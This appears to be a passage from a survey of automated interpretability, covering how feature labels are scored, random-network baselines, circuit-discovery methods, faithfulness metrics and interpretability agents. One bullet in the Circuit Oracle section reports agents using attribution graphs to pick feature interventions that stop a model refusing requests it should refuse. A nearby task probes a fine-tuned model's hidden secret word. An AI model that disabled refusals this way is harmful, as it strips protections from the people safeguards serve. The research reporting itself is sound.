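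Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons whose meaning is known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They measured how consistently each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation on uniformly sampled inputs scored highest, at 0.88. F1 scored 0.81, recall 0.67, correlation on top-and-random inputs 0.66, and a rank-based version of that correlation 0.34. They list *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity* among the papers that used the rank-based version.

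A metric can pass the checks and still be inadequate. The checks assume that we know which inputs fit the label, but in practice this information comes from a language model, which makes mistakes. The better metrics also need more texts to test rare features, because 100 uniformly sampled texts will usually contain no example of a feature that fires in one of every 1,000 texts.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

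A label can pass a good test and still describe something the model never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random parameters to see how often this might happen (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). Such a network cannot predict text, so its features cannot come from learning.

They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with the same model at the start of training and with two versions whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. One of these two versions kept the trained token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. As a control, they also fed the trained model new random numbers for every token, so that the same word had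 a different input each time it appeared. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern, as did two measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity, cosine similarity and explained variance (the share of variation in the activity that the reconstruction captures). Heap and colleagues found a gap between trained and random versions in the smaller models, and *Towards Monosemanticity* had earlier reported that scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks. The gap narrowed as the models grew, which is a problem because people most want to explain the large models.

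One measure did separate them. For each feature, the researchers took the texts that activated it most and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token t. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

The entropy H is zero if a feature fires on only one token, and it grows as the feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In the trained model, H rose from layer to layer. In the random models it stayed low, because most of their features respond to one or a few tokens, regardless of what they mean in context. For example, one feature from a model at the start of training fired on "trainers" in a text about tennis lessons, a market report on simulators and an advertisement for running shoes. Some features of the trained model had both high entropy and high label scores, so a label could describe them even though they fired on many different words.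 In the random models, labels tended to get worse as entropy rose.

Text itself may explain why random networks do so well. Each token draws on only a few of the many things that language can refer to, so its embedding may already be a sparse sum of directions. Suppose an input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a sparse list of values, D holds the directions and ε is noise. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

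Wx = (WD)z + Wε

which is a sum of the same sparse values in new directions. An autoencoder could recover those values even if W is random. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may also make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more. They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Their claim is that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, and they recommend a random network as a routine baseline.

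Many labels for the random networks may well be true. If a feature fires on the word "papers" and its label describes that, a high score is justified. But the score doesn't show that the model has learned a concept.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder holds the features' directions. In one version, the researchers started the directions at random and kept each one close to its starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). On a layer of Gemma 2 2B, labels for 200 of these features had an average detection score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained autoencoder. The restricted version also matched the normal one at changing single facts in the model's output, such as the country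 a city belongs to.

The "near random" restriction is looser than it sounds. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activity typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction held at a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point is much closer than that, but training can still set 36% of its squared length. The encoder was also free to learn, and it controls when a feature fires, which is what a label describes. Good labels are therefore less surprising here than "random" suggests. In a stricter version, the researchers froze the encoder at random values and trained only the firing thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of those features still had labels that scored above 0.7. That share is far below the normal autoencoder's, so label scores do reflect some learning, but a single label at 0.7 could easily belong to a random feature.

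Better reconstruction does not show that an autoencoder has found the true features either. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial data from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely, and trained four types of autoencoder on it. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a single dominant direction can also inflate explained variance in real models.

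### Weak firing and downstream effects

The strict test of OpenAI's labels counted any activation above zero as firing. Some of the missing half of recall may be weak activity that the labels were not written to cover, because GPT-4 had seen only the strongest examples. This is a fault in the labels if the weak activity belongs to the pattern, as it did for the "buff" feature, but not if it is only noise. A score based on strong examples alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Oikarinen and colleagues found that metrics that use activation values tend to do better than metrics that reduce them to on or off, probably because the strength of firing carries information.

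The usual labels also leave out a feature's effect on the rest of the model, which is a larger omission. Liu and Deng (2026) criticise them for this in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* and propose an alternative that uses only the weights of the autoencoder and the model, without texts or an explainer. They treat a feature as a pair of directions, one that the encoder reads from the residual stream and one that the decoder writes back to it, and compare each direction with the adjacent parts of the model.

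The written direction can be compared with the model's output vocabulary, as in VocabProj. Liu and Deng also compare the direction that the encoder reads with the token embeddings, which gives the input tokens most likely to switch the feature on. A third comparison concerns the attention heads of the next layer:

q = AttnNorm(d) · W_Q and k = AttnNorm(d) · W_K

Here d is the direction that the feature writes, AttnNorm is the rescaling applied before attention, and W_Q and W_K are one attention head's query and key matrices. The vector q describes how the feature changes which other tokens a token attends to, and k describes how it changes how strongly later tokens attend to that token. A feature could be important because it directs attention, even if it favours no recognisable word at the input or the output. A label written from the texts on which the feature fires would not describe this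 role.

Liu and Deng estimated how many features have a clear meaning at the level of words. They took the ten output tokens that each feature promotes most and checked whether those tokens had similar spellings, whether they had similar embeddings, and whether the effect was concentrated on a few tokens. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of features passed all three checks, but the exact share means little because the researchers set the thresholds themselves, at the median of one layer. The pattern across layers was more stable. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early features had a coherent set of output tokens, but over half of those in the final layer did. Coherent sets of input tokens were more common in early layers. Early features in that model are therefore easier to explain by the tokens that activate them, and late features by the tokens they promote. The usual pipeline labels both kinds from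 the texts that activate them.

In each of several layers, they then switched off 100 of the features that had passed the checks and measured the change in the score of the token that each feature promotes most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model. It was between 0.02 and 0.13 for features of similar size that had not passed. The experiment used the text that activated each feature most, so it shows what the features can do when strongly active, and weak activations may do much less. It also doesn't establish the role of the remaining features.

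### When the explainer is also the scorer

The same model often writes the labels and tests them. GPT-4 did both for OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 70B did both in the experiment with random networks. A model may then interpret its own labels in a way that nobody else would. Suppose a neuron fires on periods and question marks, and its label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". A scorer that takes "specifically" to mean "especially" will predict firing on question marks and do well, while a person who takes it to mean "only" will get all the question marks wrong.

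The explainer and scorer can also share a weakness. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to prepare tests of OpenAI's labels, its mistakes mostly concerned spelling, because a language model receives whole tokens and has no direct access to their letters. They used a short program for those labels instead. In an ordinary pipeline, an explainer with this weakness may miss a spelling pattern. If it finds the pattern, a scorer with the same weakness may be unable to apply the label and so give a true label a low score.

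Shared habits between the two models can raise a score only so far, because the scorer's answers must match the real activations, which neither model controls. In the control run by Heap and colleagues, a single model wrote and scored the labels, and the scores were still close to chance. This limit is weaker when a language model also writes the test texts, because it may produce only the kinds of example most closely associated with the label. Oikarinen and colleagues find that tests on generated inputs favour labels that are too specific, because the generated examples never cover everything that fits a label.

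The natural remedy is to have one model write the labels and a different one test them. Models from the same developer, or trained on much the same text, may still share habits, so the choice of the second model matters. Changing the scorer also changes the scores for ordinary reasons, such as one model being better at the task. To isolate the bias, a researcher could take labels from two models, A and B, and have each of them score both sets:

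bias = (s_AA − s_AB) − (s_BA − s_BB)

Here s_AB is the average score of A's labels when B is the scorer. If A scores every label 0.05 higher than B does, the two differences cancel and the result is zero. A positive result means the models do better on their own labels. An experiment that uses one model as both labeler and scorer, like those on random networks and frozen dictionaries, cannot measure this.

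Human raters provide another independent check, but the evidence from them is modest. In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, even the best automatic score, fuzzing, accounted for only about half the variation in how people ranked the labels.

An automatic score's agreement with human raters can also be misleading, because raters usually see only the inputs that activate a neuron most. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that judging whether a label fits those inputs measures only recall. If a neuron fires only on pets, for example, a rater who sees three pictures of pets will still agree that "animal" describes them all. To notice that the label is too broad, the rater would also need to see animals on which the neuron doesn't fire, such as a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the raters and the automatic score both rely mainly on inputs that make the neuron fire, they can agree and both be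 wrong about how broad the label should be.

### Using a label on other kinds of text

A high score justifies using the label to predict when the feature will fire on text like the test text, provided the test included texts that would expose a label that is too broad. How reliable the prediction is depends on how similar the new text is to the test text.

When a reasoning model abandons one approach and tries another, it often writes "wait", so a feature that fires on that word would look like a detector of backtracking. On reasoning transcripts, the labels "backtracking" and "the word wait" could get nearly the same score. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Token Scale* that "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word without any backtracking, while a traveller who finds the road blocked and turns round is backtracking even if the word never appears.

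Wang and colleagues removed the cue words from reasoning texts and tried to detect backtracking from the features of several dictionaries trained on Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model. Two dictionaries of the usual kind, which encode one token at a time, found under 5% of the cases. The researchers' own dictionary, trained on averages over longer passages, found 66%. They were comparing their method with its rivals, and they measured how well features detect backtracking, not how accurate the labels were. Still, a feature that depends on the cue word would keep its high score on ordinary transcripts and miss most backtracking written in other words. To rely on the label "backtracking" in those cases, a researcher has to score it again on texts without the cue.

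## How are circuits found automatically, and does finding one explain it?

Even a correct label for a feature doesn't show how that feature works with the rest of the model. A circuit describes how the parts connect, but there are many possible connections to check. In GPT-2 small, each attention head and MLP reads the combined output of everything before it, so there are 32,491 connections, or edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Larger models have far more. Researchers use search algorithms to identify which edges matter for a given behaviour.

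### Removing connections one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the search for a circuit into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a way to measure it. They then choose the units to work with, such as heads and MLPs. Finally, they run patching experiments to remove every connection the behaviour doesn't need. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates only the last step.

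One of their test cases is a task called Greater-Than. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. The researcher also needs corrupted prompts, which look similar but lack the pattern. In this case they contain a start year ending in 01, so that almost any end year is possible. ACDC then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save the activity on every edge.
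2. Run it on the normal prompts. Starting at the output, take one incoming edge and replace its activity with the saved version.
3. If the model's predictions hardly change, leave that edge out permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Test the other incoming edges in the same way, then move back to earlier components.

The exact rule is to remove an edge if

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

Here G is the full model, H is what remains of it at that point, and D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far H's predictions are from G's. The researcher sets the threshold τ. If τ is 0.01 and removing an edge raises the divergence from 0.040 to 0.043, the algorithm removes the edge, but if the divergence would rise to 0.065, it keeps the edge. The threshold applies to each removal separately, so thousands of small increases can add up.

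On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 edges, which all belonged to the circuit that researchers had already found by hand and included all five of its component types. Other results depended heavily on the settings. Two of the test models were tiny transformers compiled from programs, so their circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activity with zeros, but did poorly on both when it used activity from corrupted prompts instead. In another case, the order in which it tested the edges changed the result.

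### Estimating every effect at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this by estimating the effects from gradients. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses the approximation

L(edge corrupted) − L(normal) ≈ (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ · ∂L/∂e

L measures the behaviour, and e_clean and e_corr are the edge's activity on the normal and corrupted prompts. The gradient ∂L/∂e is the rate at which L changes as the edge's activity moves away from its normal value. Scoring all the edges takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that also produces gradients during training. The researcher keeps the edges whose scores are furthest from zero.

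EAP recovered human-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, but its estimates of patching effects were inaccurate. On a task about completing Python documentation, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the effects that exact patching measured, and they were typically about twice the measured size. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

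The estimates go wrong because EAP assumes that L changes at a constant rate. Suppose an edge's value e is 2 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the loss L is max(0, 1 − e). Corrupting the edge raises the loss from 0 to 1. But the loss is flat around e = 2, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives the edge a score of zero. If L is the KL divergence, every edge gets a score of zero, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been changed.

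Hanna and colleagues correct this with integrated gradients, a technique that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The score in their method, EAP-IG, is

(e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂e, with the gradient taken at x_corr + (k/m)(x_clean − x_corr)

Here x_clean and x_corr are the token embeddings of the two prompts, and k runs from 1 to m. In the example, if m is 5 and the edge's value changes evenly along the path, the gradient is −1 at 0.4 and 0.8, and 0 at 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The average is −0.4, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives 0.8, close to the true effect of 1. Five steps were also enough in practice, so the method is still much faster than exact patching.

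EAP-IG's advantage over EAP seems to come from ranking the few most important edges better. Its estimates were not consistently closer to the true effects than EAP's. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP too low. Without that edge, even circuits of several hundred edges failed completely.

### Faithfulness

Early studies judged search methods by how well their circuits matched ones that people had found. That test is impossible for behaviours nobody has studied, and Syed and colleagues point out that human-found circuits are imperfect too. The main alternative is faithfulness, which measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled:

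f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

C is the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with every component disabled. The measure m is often the logit difference. A logit is the model's score for a token before converting scores into probabilities. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the difference would be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 with everything disabled and 3.2 for the circuit alone. Faithfulness is then (3.2 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.9, so the circuit recovers 90% of the behaviour.

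That number depends on how the researcher disables the other components. The usual options are to replace their activity with zeros, with its average over many prompts, or with its values on a corrupted prompt. Zeros can put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use, so it may fail even if the disabled components were unimportant. Suppose the researcher in our example used averages instead, and got 1.5 with everything disabled and 2.5 with only the circuit active. The same circuit's faithfulness would then be only (2.5 − 1.5)/(3.5 − 1.5) = 0.5.

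Faithfulness also depends on whether it is measured in logit differences or probabilities. With the original baseline of 0.5, a smaller circuit with a logit difference of 2.0 has a faithfulness of 0.5. If "Mary" and "John" are the only likely answers, the probability of "Mary" is 0.97 in the full model, 0.62 with everything disabled and 0.88 in the circuit, which gives a faithfulness of 0.74. Averages can also hide failures on individual prompts. A circuit with a logit difference of 5.2 on half of the prompts and 1.2 on the other half still averages 3.2.

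Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices that define a test of circuit faithfulness. They include the size of the units, whether to disable components or edges, which replacement values to use, and whether to intervene at every token or only some. Each of the earlier studies they compare used a different combination, so the studies' scores can't be compared directly.

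Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If leaving out the two IOI heads that lower the probability of the right name raised the circuit's logit difference to 3.8, faithfulness would be 1.1. The circuit would then do the task better than the full model but be a less accurate description of that model.

### How the search methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) address this ambiguity in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by using two scores. They evaluate each method over a range of circuit sizes, where k is the share of the model's edges that the circuit Cₖ may contain:

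CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, so leaving out the two harmful heads would improve it. The circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the full model, and 0 is the best score. The benchmark also includes a model that the researchers trained to contain a known IOI circuit. For that model, they report the AUC for ranking edges in the true circuit above the others. These are some of the results:

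| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD: IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | CMD: hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | AUC: known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP, corrupted-prompt values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, blending the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
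| EAP-IG, blending internal activity | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole components, with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Lower CMD and higher AUC are better. EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average, although plain EAP did slightly better on the hard science questions from school exams.

Exact patching did badly in three of the four cases where the researchers could run it, even though the other methods only approximate it. On a multiple-choice task with Qwen 2.5, which the table leaves out, its CMD was 0.36, while the two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.08 and 0.05. This may be partly because the researchers used fewer prompts for exact patching, which was very slow. Exact patching also tests each edge separately, and removing many edges together can have a very different effect from the sum of their separate effects. On IOI in GPT-2 small, however, Hanna and colleagues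 also found that exact patching outperformed the approximations. Its circuits soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 when the measure was the logit difference.

The CMD scores favour methods that search with corrupted-prompt values, because the evaluation disables edges in the same way. On the known circuit, where the researchers could check the edges directly, EAP did slightly better with average values than with corrupted-prompt values.

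CMD also barely reflects how well a method finds very small circuits. If a method's circuits recovered nothing until they contained 2% of the edges and everything from then on, its CMD would be only 0.02. Yet Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, since larger ones are harder to interpret.

Later work has improved the searches. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked well. *Query Circuits* looks for the circuit behind the answer to a single prompt instead of a whole task. On questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, circuits with only 1.3% of the connections recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average, leaving about 40% unaccounted for.

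### Attribution graphs

A circuit of heads and MLPs shows where a computation happens, but each MLP contains thousands of neurons, so a single label for it explains little. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built circuits from features instead. They made a copy of an 18-layer language model, called a replacement model, and replaced its MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. In the cross-layer version, a feature in one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

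An attribution graph shows how these features influence one another on one prompt. According to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the method, the researchers hold the attention patterns and the rescaling factors fixed at their values for that prompt, which makes the interactions between features linear. The direct influence of feature s on feature t is then

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is a weight that stays constant for the prompt. The graph also contains nodes for the input tokens and for the most likely output tokens.

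The transcoder's predictions are never exact, and error nodes stand for the difference:

error = actual MLP output − transcoder's prediction

Adding these errors back makes the replacement model give the same output as the original on that prompt. But an error node has no incoming edges, because nobody has broken it down into features. If a feature receives 1.1 from one feature, 0.3 from another and 0.6 from error nodes, a reader can trace 70% of its input further back, but the other 30% is unexplained.

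Fixing the attention patterns also means the graph doesn't explain why a head attends to one token and not another. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, lists this as a limitation and adds that only about 25% of prompts give satisfying insight.

A strong direct influence is not always important to the behaviour either. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies whether a model can detect a concept that researchers have added to its activity. Switching off the 200 features that most strongly promoted the answer "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection. Switching off fewer than 200 of the features that push against "Yes" reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Someone who looked only for the strongest positive influences on the answer would have missed these features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues include interventions in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025),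 an open-source library for making these graphs, so that users can test what a graph suggests. They tried it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### What a located circuit leaves unexplained

All of these methods return a subgraph, and someone still has to work out what each part does. Conmy and colleagues describe this as a separate stage after ACDC and leave automating it to later research. Haklay and colleagues add a further stage, in which researchers group components that jointly carry out a larger step. Anthropic's release of its circuit-tracing tools included attribution graphs that it had not yet analysed.

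Measuring a circuit's faithfulness doesn't test an explanation of how the circuit works. The letter-counting circuit runs on the model's own components, so its faithfulness is the same whether a researcher writes, correctly, that its attention head weights all positions equally or writes that the head gives extra weight to each x. To find out which explanation is right, the researcher has to look at the attention weights or run another experiment.

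Overlap between two circuits' components is also weak evidence that the behaviours share a mechanism. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the circuit for naming a word's category, as in "diamonds, and other gems". The circuits' components had an intersection over union of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% of the model's performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on categories. The category circuit is much larger, which may explain part of the difference.

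The second half of MIB comes closer to testing an explanation. A researcher writes down a hypothesis about the steps of a computation, then looks for the activity in the model that holds one of the hypothesized variables. For two-digit addition, one hypothesis is that the model stores whether to carry a one. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so if the researcher has found the right activity, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

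In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method produced the predicted answer 65% of the time at its best layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the best result was 44%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better overall than ordinary neurons. But EAP-IG's circuits for arithmetic in the same Llama model had a CMD of 0.00 to two decimal places. The search could thus locate the computation almost perfectly even though a simple account of one of its steps often made the wrong prediction. The hypothesis may be wrong, or the methods may have missed the activity that holds the carry, because they searched only a few token positions.

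### Reading a graph with language models

Attribution graphs need the same work. Even for short prompts, they contain thousands of nodes, according to Birardi and Paulo in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. People usually make them readable by merging related features into "supernodes".

*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a simple way to automate this by giving a language model the feature labels and having it form the groups. These groups scored as well as human-made ones on automatic measures of interpretability. The researchers also tried two-step prompts about capitals. For example, a model can name the capital of the state that contains Dallas by first identifying Texas. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts.

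In this task the researchers knew which intermediate step to look for, and a feature labelled "Texas" is easy to recognise. Grouping by label is less reliable when the labels are wrong or describe only what activates a feature. Birardi and Paulo warn that existing methods often produce labels that nobody has checked by intervention.

Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) go further in *Circuit Oracle*, a paper from two workshops at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their team of language-model agents answers questions about a model in plain English, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features. The agents follow edges from node to node through an attribution graph and can take several steps before they answer. They need no extra training, but for each kind of task the researchers give them a written prompt and suitable tools, including one that amplifies or suppresses a feature.

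They tested the system on three tasks:

- **Irrelevant features in a probe.** A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity. It may learn to rely on the wrong thing, such as a person's gender when it should identify their profession. The agents look for features of this kind in the probe's circuit. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had earlier relied on human judgement to decide which features to remove from a classifier.
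- **Hidden knowledge.** The researchers used models that had been through extra training for the game Taboo, in which a player gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The agents have to find the word.
- **Jailbreaking.** The agents use the graph to choose interventions on features that stop a model from refusing requests it should refuse.

Tan and colleagues report that on all three tasks, the system matched or exceeded task-specific methods that don't use the graph. This is good evidence that agents can get useful information from an attribution graph without an expert to read it, but weaker evidence that they can explain a circuit, because an agent can find a secret word from a few features that point to it without working out how the model chooses its hints. Agents such as HyVE, from Khan and colleagues, try to explain circuits directly by running experiments on each component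 of a circuit that a search has already found.

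## What do interpretability agents do, and how often are they right where the answer is known?

An interpretability agent, unlike a one-shot pipeline, can revise its explanation after each experiment. Suppose an agent looks at a few texts on which the "don't stop" feature fires and guesses that the feature detects the word "stop". To test this, it writes "the bus stop is closed", runs the model and finds the feature inactive. It changes its guess to "stop" after "don't", then tries "I won't stop". The feature fires, so the agent revises its guess again.

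Most systems observe, form a hypothesis, design an intervention, run it, revise the hypothesis and repeat. The intervention can change the input or the model's internal activity, as in activation patching. An agent can therefore look for cases that would disprove its explanation, which a random sample of text may never contain. But the same language model usually proposes the explanation, picks the test and interprets the result, so a weak test can make a wrong explanation look confirmed. To measure how often agents are right, researchers need to test them on objects whose workings are already known.

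### FIND and MAIA

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests interpretability agents on more than 2,000 small generated functions whose behavior is already known. Some do arithmetic or edit strings of letters. Others imitate a neuron by scoring, from 0 to 1, how closely a word fits a hidden concept. Still others map one thing to another, such as countries to capitals, with exceptions for the agent to discover. The agent can't look inside a function, so it chooses inputs, reads the outputs and then writes a description of what the function does.

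GPT-4 was the best of the four models tested, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. In two transcripts, it collected the right data and misread it. The hidden concept in the first was road transport. GPT-4 found that "car" and "bus" both returned 0.98 and "train" only 0.13, tested more vehicles, and concluded that the function responds to ground transportation. That description is too broad because it includes trains, which GPT-4 had already found to score low. In the second transcript, a numerical function fell from 8.05 at x = 5 to 0.76 at x = 8. GPT-4 had both values but wrote that the drop lay between −6 and 0.

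The success rate also depended on the test. Given GPT-4's descriptions of string functions, another model picked the right input-output pair from three options 82% of the time. When GPT-4 had to write code that reproduced the same functions exactly, it succeeded 23% of the time.

Running experiments did not always help. On functions with a hidden concept, GPT-4 succeeded 56% of the time when it started from nothing and 89% when it only read ten prepared examples, two of which fitted the concept. Running experiments after reading the examples did not improve that result. On functions that map one thing to another, GPT-4 succeeded 74% of the time with prepared examples alone and 92% when it then ran experiments. Without prepared examples, the agents tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help find a concept as narrow as the study of spiders.

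MAIA, from an overlapping team, applied the loop to real vision models. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, tools it could combine in short programs. MAIA often began with a tool that retrieves the 15 images that most activate a neuron. Other tools generate or edit images, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse. MAIA could also ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe images without telling it the current hypothesis, which the researchers hoped would limit confirmation bias.

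Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN, an earlier one-shot method, on 100 neurons from each of three models. Human experts described a quarter of the neurons using MAIA's tools. For each description, a language model proposed images that should or should not activate the neuron, and the researchers generated the images and measured the neuron's response. MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three models, and often about as well as the experts'. However, the test images were based only on the descriptions being compared, so if a neuron responded to trains and dogs but every description mentioned only trains, the test would probably contain no dogs. They also found that MAIA still needed human steering because it tended to confirm its own hypotheses and draw conclusions from small samples.

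A later comparison was less favourable to agents. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used human raters to estimate how well descriptions of vision neurons correlated with activations on all inputs, including those that activate a neuron only weakly. Linear Explanations did best overall, ahead of methods based on language models, including MAIA. It runs no experiments and describes a neuron as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. The measure may suit this method, since a weighted sum can track how strongly a neuron fires better than a short phrase can. Later work still builds on MAIA. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that can reuse the results of earlier experiments in later code, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts, with a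 limit of 25 rounds.

### Agents for sparse autoencoder features

Agents that interpret language models have to choose which features to explain and how to explain them. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a separate loop for each task.

The discovery loop starts from prompts in labelled groups, such as one group per language. It records how active every feature is on every prompt and uses a statistical test to find features that are more active in one group than in the rest. It then drops features for which this difference is small and has a language model screen what remains. Most candidates fail the screening. For the Romance languages, the search returned 2,453 features and the screening kept 18.

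The explanation loop starts from a one-shot label. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar texts that should not, then runs them all through the model. It orders competing labels by their average rank on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing. It then looks at where the best label did badly and revises it. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

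For one feature of Gemma 2 2B, the one-shot label was expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The agent's revision added that the texts were in informal French. The feature was no more active on texts the agent wrote for the one-shot label than on the controls. On texts written for the best revision, it was about 2.5 standard deviations more active than on the controls.

The overall gain is harder to judge. For each feature, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked the one-shot label together with up to four revisions. A revision came first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But with four revisions and one one-shot label, a revision would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good, or closer to 50% if the revisions were so alike that they all ranked high or low together. GPT-4o mini's rate is between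 those two values and the other two rates are close to 80%, so the results are compatible with anything from no improvement to a substantial one. Comparing only the final label with the first would have given a clearer answer.

The French feature also shows how noisy the tests are. Two revisions of its label described informal French phrases in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, in slightly different words. The first produced a difference of 2.2 standard deviations in the right direction, and the second produced a difference of 0.7 in the wrong direction. Since the labels mean almost the same thing, most of that gap must come from the particular texts the agent wrote.

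Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had something closer to a known answer for a transformer trained with most of its weights forced to zero. Gao and colleagues had spent about one researcher-day tracing four of its neurons that handle quotation marks in Python code. The discovery loop found two of them in under two minutes. One of the two it missed fires on both single and double quotation marks, so a search for differences between the two types could not have found it.

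### Circuits with known roles

AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark from Khan and colleagues, scores explanations of circuits against a known answer. This can show how many are correct, which ranking labels against one another can't. The benchmark consists of 84 small transformers that carry out simple tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. Each one began as a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A compiler turned the program into a transformer, and further training made its parameters more realistic while keeping each program variable in its assigned component and discouraging the other components from contributing.

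The researchers traced each component of every circuit back to its variable in the program and wrote a short description of its role. There are 163 components, slightly under two per circuit on average, and the largest circuit has ten. Each component also has one of five tags:

- **Indicator** (15 components): detects a property of one token, such as whether it is an x.
- **Mapper** (72): converts the value at each position into another value.
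- **Combiner** (33): merges two or more signals into one.
- **Aggregator** (32): summarises several positions, for example as a count.
- **Router** (11): copies content from one position to another.

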